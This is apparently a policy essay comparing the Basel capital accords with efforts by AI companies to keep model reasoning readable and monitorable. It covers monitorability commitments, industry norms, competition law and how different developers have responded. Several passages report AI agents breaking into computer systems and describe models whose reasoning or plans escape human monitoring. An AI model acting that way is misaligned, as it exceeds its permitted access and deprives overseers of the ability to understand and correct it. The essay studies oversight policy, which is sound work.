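Under the 1988 accord, a bank needed capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Euromoney's *Basel I* gives the main weights as 100% for loans to companies, 50% for mortgages and zero for government debt. A bank therefore needed at least $8 of capital for every $100 of company loans, $4 for every $100 of mortgages and none for government debt.

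Suppose the bank earns 1 a year on its 100 of company loans after interest and other costs, a 12.5% return on its 8 of capital. A foreign rival whose regulator requires only 4 of capital earns about 25% on the same loans. The rival could charge borrowers half a percentage point less and still match the first bank's return. But if both banks lose 6 on their loans, the first still has 2 of capital, while the rival can't repay its creditors in full.

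Like the careful grid vendor, a bank that holds more capital than its rival pays for its caution alone, and its rival's failure could still hurt it because banks lend to one another.

### From the debt crisis to the accord

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other Latin American countries soon had the same trouble. The largest American banks had lent more than their entire capital to developing countries. In 1983 Congress told regulators to set minimum capital levels and to press for stronger banks abroad. American banks complained that they would lose business under higher requirements unless their thinly capitalised foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, had to meet them too.

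The Basel Committee's members were slow to agree on a common standard. In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint standard. Few international banks could stay out of both New York and London, and the two countries could apply their standard to foreign banks that wanted to do business there. Japan reached an agreement with them later that year. The Committee published a proposal in December, and the central bank governors approved the accord in July 1988, 18 months after the US-UK announcement. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

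Japan won a concession on what counted as capital. Its banks had large shareholdings in other companies, and the accord let them count 45% of their unrealised gains on them as capital. When Tokyo share prices collapsed after 1989, much of that capital disappeared.

### A shared interest or a cost for rivals

The *History of the Basel Committee*, an official account by the BIS, which hosts the Committee, says the accord was meant to make the banking system more stable and to remove "a source of competitive inequality". Scholars disagree about which aim explains the agreement.

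The political scientist Ethan Kapstein, whose *Supervising International Banks* (1991) examines the accord's origins, emphasised regulators' shared interest in safety. In an earlier article he described a "regulator's dilemma", in which each regulator wanted safer banks but feared putting its own banks at a disadvantage. A common standard let them all improve safety without that risk. On this reading, bank regulators were in something like an assurance game, although Kapstein also recognised that American and British pressure played a part.

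Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that American domestic politics drove the accord. Politicians wanted to impose stricter rules on American banks without making them less competitive, and an international agreement pushed some of the cost onto foreign banks. Oatley and Nabors conclude that the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its financial power to remove the option of carrying on as before.

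Suppose a Japanese bank earns 8 with thin capital and would earn 5 under the accord. It would prefer no accord. But if refusing meant losing New York and London business worth 4, it would earn only 4, so it accepts. It still earns less than it did before the pressure began, so its signature shows only that it preferred the rule to exclusion.

The timing supports Oatley and Nabors, since years of discussion produced no common standard until two countries threatened to act alone. But coercion explains the accord's later spread less well. Quillin, who studied the negotiations, notes that more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had campaigned systematically for its spread. Regulators wanted to be seen enforcing it, and banks wanted to comply. Shared concern about safety probably put the subject on the agenda, and pressure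 from the two countries then settled the terms.

For AI, this means even rivals who want the same protection may need pressure to agree. It also gives some support to critics who fear that leading companies would write a legibility rule to suit themselves.

### When banks measured their own risk

The original weights were simple enough to apply the same way everywhere, but they were crude. Banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to a sound company as against a loan to a shaky one, which usually paid more interest. The Cato Institute, an American think tank generally sceptical of regulation, argued that the accord encouraged banks to take greater risks without holding correspondingly more capital, and that it did not make competition between banks fairer.

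According to Ward, a researcher at Cambridge, the majority view before the Committee revised the accord was that regulators should rely less on fixed rules and more on banks' own systems for measuring risk. Basel II, published in 2004, largely followed that view. With its regulator's approval, a bank could use an internal model to estimate how likely each borrower was to default and how much the bank would then lose. Those estimates determined how much capital the bank had to hold.

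This gave banks a reason to prefer models that produced low estimates. If one bank's model gave a loan a weight of 80% and another's gave it 50%, the first bank needed capital equal to 6.4% of the loan and the second needed only 4%.

In June 2007, the British bank Northern Rock's regulator allowed it to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. This lowered its requirement, so the bank raised its dividend the next month. In September it asked the Bank of England for emergency funding, and depositors queued to take out their money. More capital might not have saved Northern Rock, which failed because it could no longer borrow, but its regulator had approved the lower requirement less than three months before.

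In 2013 the Basel Committee published a comparison in which 32 large banks assessed loans to the same governments, banks and companies. Their estimates differed enough that, in the extreme case, two banks with the same loans and the same capital could report capital ratios of 8% and 12%, two percentage points either side of a 10% benchmark. Most differences were smaller, and 22 of the 32 banks were within one point of the benchmark. The Committee also found that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights for lending came from real differences in what they held. The models therefore contained useful information, but outsiders could not easily tell a safer bank from one with a more generous model.

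The final part of Basel III, which the Committee agreed in December 2017, limits how much banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the figure under the Committee's standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, it then needs 5.8 of capital instead of 4.

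A pact on AI could use a similar limit. Suppose the grid vendor tests its own engineers and reports that they understood 95% of its plans, while an independent examiner finds that other qualified engineers understood 70%. The pact could let the vendor claim at most five points more than the examiner's figure, or 75%. The same limit could apply to developers' own monitorability tests. The limit would work only if the examiner's test were reasonably sound, because a poor test would replace the vendor's errors with the examiner's.

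### Waiting for the United States

Nine years after the Committee completed Basel III, the three jurisdictions with the most influence over international banking have still not fully implemented it.

| | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Regulators expect to approve final rules by the end of the month |
| European Union | Most rules have applied since January 2025. Rules for trading risk start in January 2027, with an adjustment that offsets higher requirements until the end of 2029 |
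| United Kingdom | Most rules start in January 2027. Rules for banks' own models of trading risk start in January 2028 |

American regulators first proposed their version in July 2023. It would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports. After heavy lobbying by the banks, regulators replaced the proposal in March 2026 with a plan that would reduce core capital at the largest banks by up to 4.8%, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) calls this a significant victory for the banks.

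The American plan also leaves out Basel III's floor on the results of banks' own models, as Wilkes (2026) reported in *Europe's next chore*. The floor matters much less here, because the plan stops the largest banks from using those models to set capital for ordinary lending.

Other countries waited to see what the Americans would do. In January 2025 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority moved its starting date from 2026 to 2027 so that American plans could become clearer. The EU put off its trading rules twice, until January 2027, to stay in line with other jurisdictions. The March proposal did not end the uncertainty because it had no implementation date (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

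In June 2026 the Commission decided to start the trading rules on time but multiply the resulting capital requirement by a factor that cancels the increase for banks that would otherwise need more capital. For example, a bank that needs 10 units of capital for its trading under the old rules and 13 under the new ones would still do all the new calculations, but a multiplier of about 0.77 would bring the 13 back to 10. AFME (2026), which represents banks in European financial markets, welcomed the decision.

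The Commission presented the adjustment as temporary, but Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that it was already planning permanent changes to match American competition. It was still working on them in early December. American influence, which helped raise other countries' banking standards in 1988, is now helping to lower them.

The retreat has other causes besides competition with American banks. The Bank of England also plans to cut requirements for the largest UK-focused lenders by 0.6 percentage points because its review found that existing rules burdened them disproportionately, according to The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*. The EU has applied Basel III, except its trading rules, for almost two years. Both the EU and Britain delayed the trading rules longest, and trading is where their banks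 compete most directly with American ones.

Rivals that adopted a legibility rule might similarly apply it promptly to a local service, such as a city's water supply, but keep postponing it for AI research, where a small disadvantage could matter most. Each could say it was still committed and was only waiting for the other.

A fixed final date would make delay harder. When Britain delayed the start of its Basel rules by a year, it shortened the transition and kept 1 January 2030 as the date for full implementation. The grid vendors could likewise agree that their rule would take effect on a certain date unless an independent body confirmed that one of them had withdrawn. They could still break that promise, but they could not postpone the rule just by waiting.

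### Banks and AI developers compared

Several features of banking helped regulators to agree on a rule and enforce it. AI proposals reproduce some of them.

| Feature | In banking | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A countable quantity | Capital as a share of weighted assets | Limits on training computation in MIRI's draft treaty, or on opaque serial depth |
| Resident supervisors | Examiners based in the largest banks | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
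| Control of market access | Permission to operate in New York and London | The EU's power to restrict or recall models |
| A recent crisis | The debt crisis of 1982 | The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 |
| Few major centres | New York, London and Tokyo | Plan A, which starts with the United States and China |
| Protection of secrets | Supervisors see private records, and the public sees ratios | Sealed computing, and evaluators who publish only their conclusions |

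Embedded evaluators work inside the companies they assess, as bank examiners do, but they lack examiners' legal powers. American examiners can legally demand a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to raise capital or stop a practice. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated what they could see. A legislature could remove most of these differences by creating a public inspectorate, which would also need people able to judge an AI's plans.

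The Brussels effect depends on market access, which also gives regulators less leverage in AI than in banking. A bank that wanted to deal in dollars had little choice but to deal with New York, while a grid operator can download an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

Japan also depended on the United States for security and export markets. China does not, and the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips. The United States could offer to relax those restrictions in return for compliance, but relaxing them would strengthen the rival it was trying to restrain.

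The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but it did not threaten to bankrupt the leading AI companies, as the debt crisis threatened to bankrupt the largest American banks. No proposal can create such a crisis, and nobody should want one, but governments can prepare for one. The Basel Committee dates from 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, so regulators had been meeting for years when Mexico stopped paying its debts. The US-China dialogue could become a similar forum if its members tested possible wordings for an agreement before an accident made one urgent.

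Agreement is easier when a few firms dominate an industry, as in banking and AI, but firms outside the agreement can still compete. Banks lose business to lenders that capital rules do not cover. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* reports that American regulators want lower risk weights for some loans, partly to keep lending from moving outside the regulated banks. Trailing AI developers using open-weight models could put the same pressure on a pact among the leading ones.

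Basel also handles secrecy in a way that would be hard to copy between the United States and China. Each country's supervisors see their own banks' confidential records, while foreign regulators rely mostly on published accounts and on the home supervisor's competence. The Committee reviews whether members' rules match its standards. In 2014 it judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", mainly because of how they treated lending and derivatives. The Committee could only publish its verdict, and the EU kept the derivatives exemption that had earned it the worst grade.

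Members can tolerate such weak enforcement partly because a badly capitalised bank endangers its own country first, and partly because a bank that hides its losses will often run out of money eventually. A secret AI system that acts on plans nobody understands might only benefit its owner for years. If an accident then revealed the breach, penalties might come too late to restore the rival's position.

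### How far the analogy reaches

The accord shows that competitors can accept a common rule that lowers their profits, that two jurisdictions can start the process without a treaty, and that agreement can come quickly when those who refuse stand to lose a lot. But agreeing on a rule does not guarantee safety. Many banks that failed or needed rescuing in 2008 had met their capital requirements shortly before.

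The Basel accord also doesn't show that rivals would accept a limit no matter how much they had to give up. When all banks hold more capital, they can usually pass some of the cost on to borrowers. No bank expects to gain a permanent lead by holding less capital, but a developer might expect to gain one from AI whose plans humans can't understand. The accord's original members were also mostly allies, with similar accounting systems and courts that could enforce the rules on their own banks.

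The most important difference is probably that regulators can measure capital, as they could measure tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, but have no unit for how well humans understand a plan. Legal powers for inspectors or bargaining over market access would not provide one. Measurement was the hard part even in banking. The minimum capital ratio has stayed at 8% since 1988, with extra buffers added on top, but regulators have spent most of that time arguing about how to weight assets by risk.

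In a legibility rule, a pass mark, such as eight correct answers out of ten, would play the role of the 8% capital minimum. Two grid vendors could agree on that number quickly, but they would disagree about the test itself. Judging by Basel, it would be better to settle those disagreements before signing, and to be cautious about letting either vendor replace the common test with its own.

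## What AI companies have done when asked to keep reasoning readable

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly asked AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. The companies' answers are the closest thing to a test of whether rivals would sign a rule limiting AI to plans humans can understand, since nobody is known to have asked them to sign one. The test is imperfect, because a company could keep its models' reasoning readable and still let them act on plans nobody understands.

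A company can answer such a request by endorsing a principle, publishing evidence, accepting a limit or accepting outside checks. The grid vendor, for example, could agree that engineers ought to understand its plans, publish the share of plans they understood, promise to carry out only those plans, or let an inspector question the engineers. The vendor would risk almost nothing by endorsing the principle, but the promise could lose it a contract, and the inspector could catch it breaking the promise.

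### The joint paper of July 2025

The 2025 joint paper on chains of thought had 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one at Meta. Most of the others worked at research organisations, universities or the UK's AI Security Institute. None worked at xAI or a Chinese developer. The paper gave its authors' own views, so it did not commit their employers to anything.

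Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They left developers a lot of discretion. A developer could stop publishing if the tests proved to have no safety value for its purposes. If it was considering a new design without readable reasoning, it "might consider whether to proceed" and explain its decision in the system card if it released the model, but it would not have to explain a model that it used only internally.

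Some of this caution was scientific. Korbak and colleagues thought that training a model's reasoning directly might make the model much safer, even if the reasoning became somewhat harder to monitor. A firm promise to preserve monitorability could have ruled out such training.

The paper still helped rivals coordinate by giving them a common list of measures and showing each company that senior researchers at the others saw the same danger. But it set no minimum score, starting date or penalty, so a company could hardly violate it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported the fall in monitorability, as the paper had recommended. It did not publish the design, although Kahn reports that Pachocki, one of the paper's authors, promised more details later.

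### The Frontier Model Forum's norms

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, turned much of the paper's advice into recommended industry norms on 27 January 2026. Each of the first three norms has its own qualification.

| What the Frontier Model Forum recommends | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Develop tests of monitorability and publish the results | Report them "as appropriate", once standard tests exist |
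| Avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" | "All else equal" and "where appropriate" |
| Prefer designs that need written reasoning for long problems | "All else equal", and only until other tools give similar insight into a model |
| Use monitorability scores to guide decisions about design, data and training | No separate qualification |

The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations, so companies that had followed none of these norms could still claim to accept them.

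People outside the companies seem to have expected more. After the first reports about Astra, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if they were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The Forum's text contains no such redline. OpenAI could reply that all else is not equal when a design is more efficient, and that Astra still has to write out its reasoning on hard problems. Rivals who sign a text this loose may each believe that the others have promised more than they have.

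### The attempt at a joint commitment

In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing plans for models that could reason longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build them. According to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, Mikita Balesni of OpenAI sent a link to about two dozen colleagues, including Pachocki.

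By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. The newspaper's account mentions no numerical limit, starting date, inspector or penalty.

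Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed a commitment based on test results in a public online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. One participant also wanted a limit on design, and argued that companies should agree to it immediately, before they had invested heavily in latent reasoning and while political support was strong. Another doubted that anyone could write rules against "neuralese" precisely enough to enforce them consistently.

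Astra's release in September made the question more urgent. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies following the precedent and going further. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, which he said would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

A week after the release, Redwood Research published its disclosure scheme, which asked for much less than a ban. To ease companies' fears about their secrets, outside assessors could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims, without needing to see a model's design. This would be quick to arrange but would work only if employees felt free to talk.

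OpenAI is the only company known to have directly answered the call for a joint commitment. In a statement on 9 October, which the Financial Express reproduced, its research leaders agreed that "preserving the monitorability of frontier models requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This goes further than the Forum's norms because it accepts that companies, including OpenAI, should make a commitment. But OpenAI did not propose a text or say what it would do if only some rivals signed. The closest thing to a follow-up is Pachocki's "common limits" of November, which concern AI development in general.

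Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers have given no known public answer. Hubinger made his proposal on his own behalf. As of early December 2026, rival companies are not known to have signed any agreement to keep reasoning readable, although they could be negotiating one privately.

### What the companies did sign

Rivals signed other joint texts that same autumn, so they were not simply unwilling to sign together. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of the voluntary accord that President Trump published on 29 September. Under the accord, each company is asked to monitor its models, set up an internal team to verify safety, hire an external auditor and give a board committee oversight.

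Critics quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* objected that the White House's AI safety pact does not define terms such as "alignment" or explain how to measure them. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the pact also carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their controls should ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the reported milestones mentions readable reasoning. An auditor might read a model's chain of thought to check those controls, but a company could also meet the milestones by monitoring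 only what its models do.

Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere, also joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The signatories also promised to develop common technical standards, which could include one for readable reasoning, but the reported terms don't require it.

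### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. All three had helped write the 2025 joint paper while working elsewhere.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three people it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, but gave no details. The leaders also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. A spokeswoman said that some of them had used the messaging app Signal, which OpenAI had not approved, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

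The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. According to Understanding AI, they say they were given different reasons. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

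Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them for their work on safety. OpenAI denies this. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

The dismissals may have hindered a joint commitment, whatever the motive. The researchers' open letter said Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on preserving monitorability (quoted in Associated Press, 2026). Korbak reports that former colleagues are afraid to talk to outsiders. That fear would slow such work, because people drafting a joint limit on model design have to discuss how their employers' models work, and those designs are among the companies' most valuable secrets. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A legibility rule would be easier to negotiate, since two grid vendors can agree on how to test engineers' understanding of a plan without telling each other how their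 planners reason.

The letter also asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability and keep its promise to admit outside assessors. One of OpenAI's research leaders told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. As the blogger thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said this whether or not it agreed. It has since signed agreements with four assessors, which are better evidence of its intentions than the memo, but only on admitting assessors.

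### Competition law

Companies that want a joint limit may hesitate to sign one because competition law forbids some agreements between rivals. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output almost automatically, and judge most others by their effects on competition. EU law expressly forbids agreements that restrict competition by limiting technical development, unless they meet conditions such as giving consumers a fair share of the benefits. China's Anti-Monopoly Law similarly bans agreements to restrict new technology, with exemptions.

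Suppose the two grid vendors agree not to run any plan until engineers have passed a test on it. This looks like a safety standard, because each vendor can still serve as many grids as it likes, at any price, and compete to produce clearer plans. If they instead agree to serve no more than ten grids each, or to delay their next planners by six months, they are limiting output or development. An agreement not to use latent reasoning falls between these cases, because it leaves sales unrestricted but rules out one way of improving the product.

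In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. But the Commission did not object to the carmakers standardising the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid. AI developers would have a stronger case than the carmakers because they would be trying to make their products safer, not avoiding an improvement that would benefit the public. A regulator might still ask whether they needed to give up a whole line of research.

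If AI developers defended a common standard only by saying that racing is dangerous, a court could reject that argument under antitrust law. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because rivals cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers would have a better defense if they showed that a common standard helps customers compare products and trust them.

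Even a genuine safety standard can be illegal if companies use it to exclude a rival. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring, packed a standards association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that competition law could apply to what they had done. AI companies would therefore face less legal risk if an independent body wrote any standard for readable reasoning and smaller developers had a say in it.

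Competition law also makes it awkward for a developer to commit to a limit only if its rivals do. A developer that restrains itself without consulting anyone has made no agreement, so it has little to fear from competition law, but it risks losing customers to a rival that does not follow. It can remove that risk by making its promise depend on the rival's, though this increases its legal risk. In the United States, rivals can largely avoid this problem by jointly asking for legislation, which competition law generally allows. Hubinger's suggested joint statement could make that request. Once a law required the limit, companies would no longer need to agree on it among themselves.

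Company leaders disagreed in 2026 about whether they needed exemptions from American law. Amodei said coordination in specific areas would require some, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman told the public OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Both could be right, since publishing test results or giving evaluators access carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

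The Business Times also noted that it was unclear whether the authorities would let companies coordinate the pace of development. The clearest comment from an official is discouraging. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the leading companies' safety campaign as a strategy to shut out competitors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. That newsletter makes the same accusation, so its summary of his views deserves some caution. There is no known exemption for a pact on readable reasoning.

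A standards body with official backing might reduce the risk. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the private regulator that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could adopt a common test of how well a system's reasoning can be monitored, or of whether people understand its plans.

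### The companies compared

The table shows what companies have done about readable reasoning, based on earlier evidence about disclosure, METR's study of four companies and the EU's Code of Practice.

| Developer | Endorsing the principle | Publishing evidence | Accepting a limit | Accepting outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six authors of the 2025 paper, and a company statement in October 2026 | Some test results, including Astra's fall in monitorability | None with rivals, but says it restricted looping in Astra | METR read raw reasoning. Signed the EU Code. Apollo's assessment agreed |
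| Anthropic | Five authors, and Forum membership | Some test results | None known | METR read raw reasoning. Signed the EU Code |
| Google DeepMind | Eleven authors, and Google's Forum membership | Some test results, and a method for measuring opaque serial depth | None known | METR read raw reasoning. Google signed the EU Code |
| Meta | One author, and Forum membership | None known | None known | METR read raw reasoning. Not on the list of EU Code signatories |
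| xAI | None known | None known | None known | Signed the EU Code's safety chapter |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | None known | DeepSeek reported what readability cost its R1 model. Both publish open-weight models | None known | None known. Not on the list of EU Code signatories |

A company marked "None known" may have said nothing in public or attracted less attention from English-language reporters, so the label is not evidence that the company refused. The entries for authors show what some employees believed, which may differ from their employer's policy.

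Open-weight developers are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can download a model such as DeepSeek's, read its chains of thought and calculate its opaque serial depth, as Sheffield and colleagues did. Outsiders cannot do this for Astra, even though OpenAI has endorsed the principle and DeepSeek is not known to have done so. But outsiders cannot tell from a published model what its developer uses internally.

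### How the five views explain this record

The table shows many endorsements and no joint limit, as the pessimistic view predicts. Anthropic said in 2026 that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a company that continued while others paused could take the lead (Quartz, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended dropping the company's promise to pause by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. The pessimistic view is worse at explaining OpenAI's claim that it restricted looping in Astra when no agreement required it to.

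People who expect rivals to accept a shared rule could see this as an unfinished negotiation. Kaplan objected to acting alone, and OpenAI said it should be part of an industry-wide commitment. There may be no signed text because companies disagree over wording, fear exposing secrets or have doubts about competition law. But a company could have published a promise that took effect only when its rivals signed, and none is known to have done so. Competition law makes that harder, though it would not have stopped a company from publicly asking legislators to impose the limit.

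One view is that buyers and courts will reward understandable AI. On that view, companies have done little so far because the rewards are still weak or favor AI that is harder to understand. Business customers were complaining about cost when OpenAI adopted a more efficient design. Courts may come to matter more than customers. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The lawsuit could encourage developers to keep reasoning readable so that they can catch such incidents earlier, or discourage them from keeping records that a court might use against them.

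The Brussels effect better explains the outside checks. Of the texts that several rivals are known to have signed, only the EU Code sets specific duties about chains of thought. Constantin points out that the Code turned the 2025 paper's request for reporting into a filing to the AI Office. xAI accepted those duties too, although none of its staff helped write the paper. But European officials asked for access and reports, not for a limit, and companies gave them no more than that.

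If governments want understandable AI for their own control, the companies may have accepted no limit because no government demanded one. The White House asked for auditors and internal controls, and six companies agreed and later accepted dates. They might respond as quickly to a demand for readable reasoning. But AI Central argues that every signatory already had the controls the accord describes. If so, their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept a demand that made their models slower or less capable.
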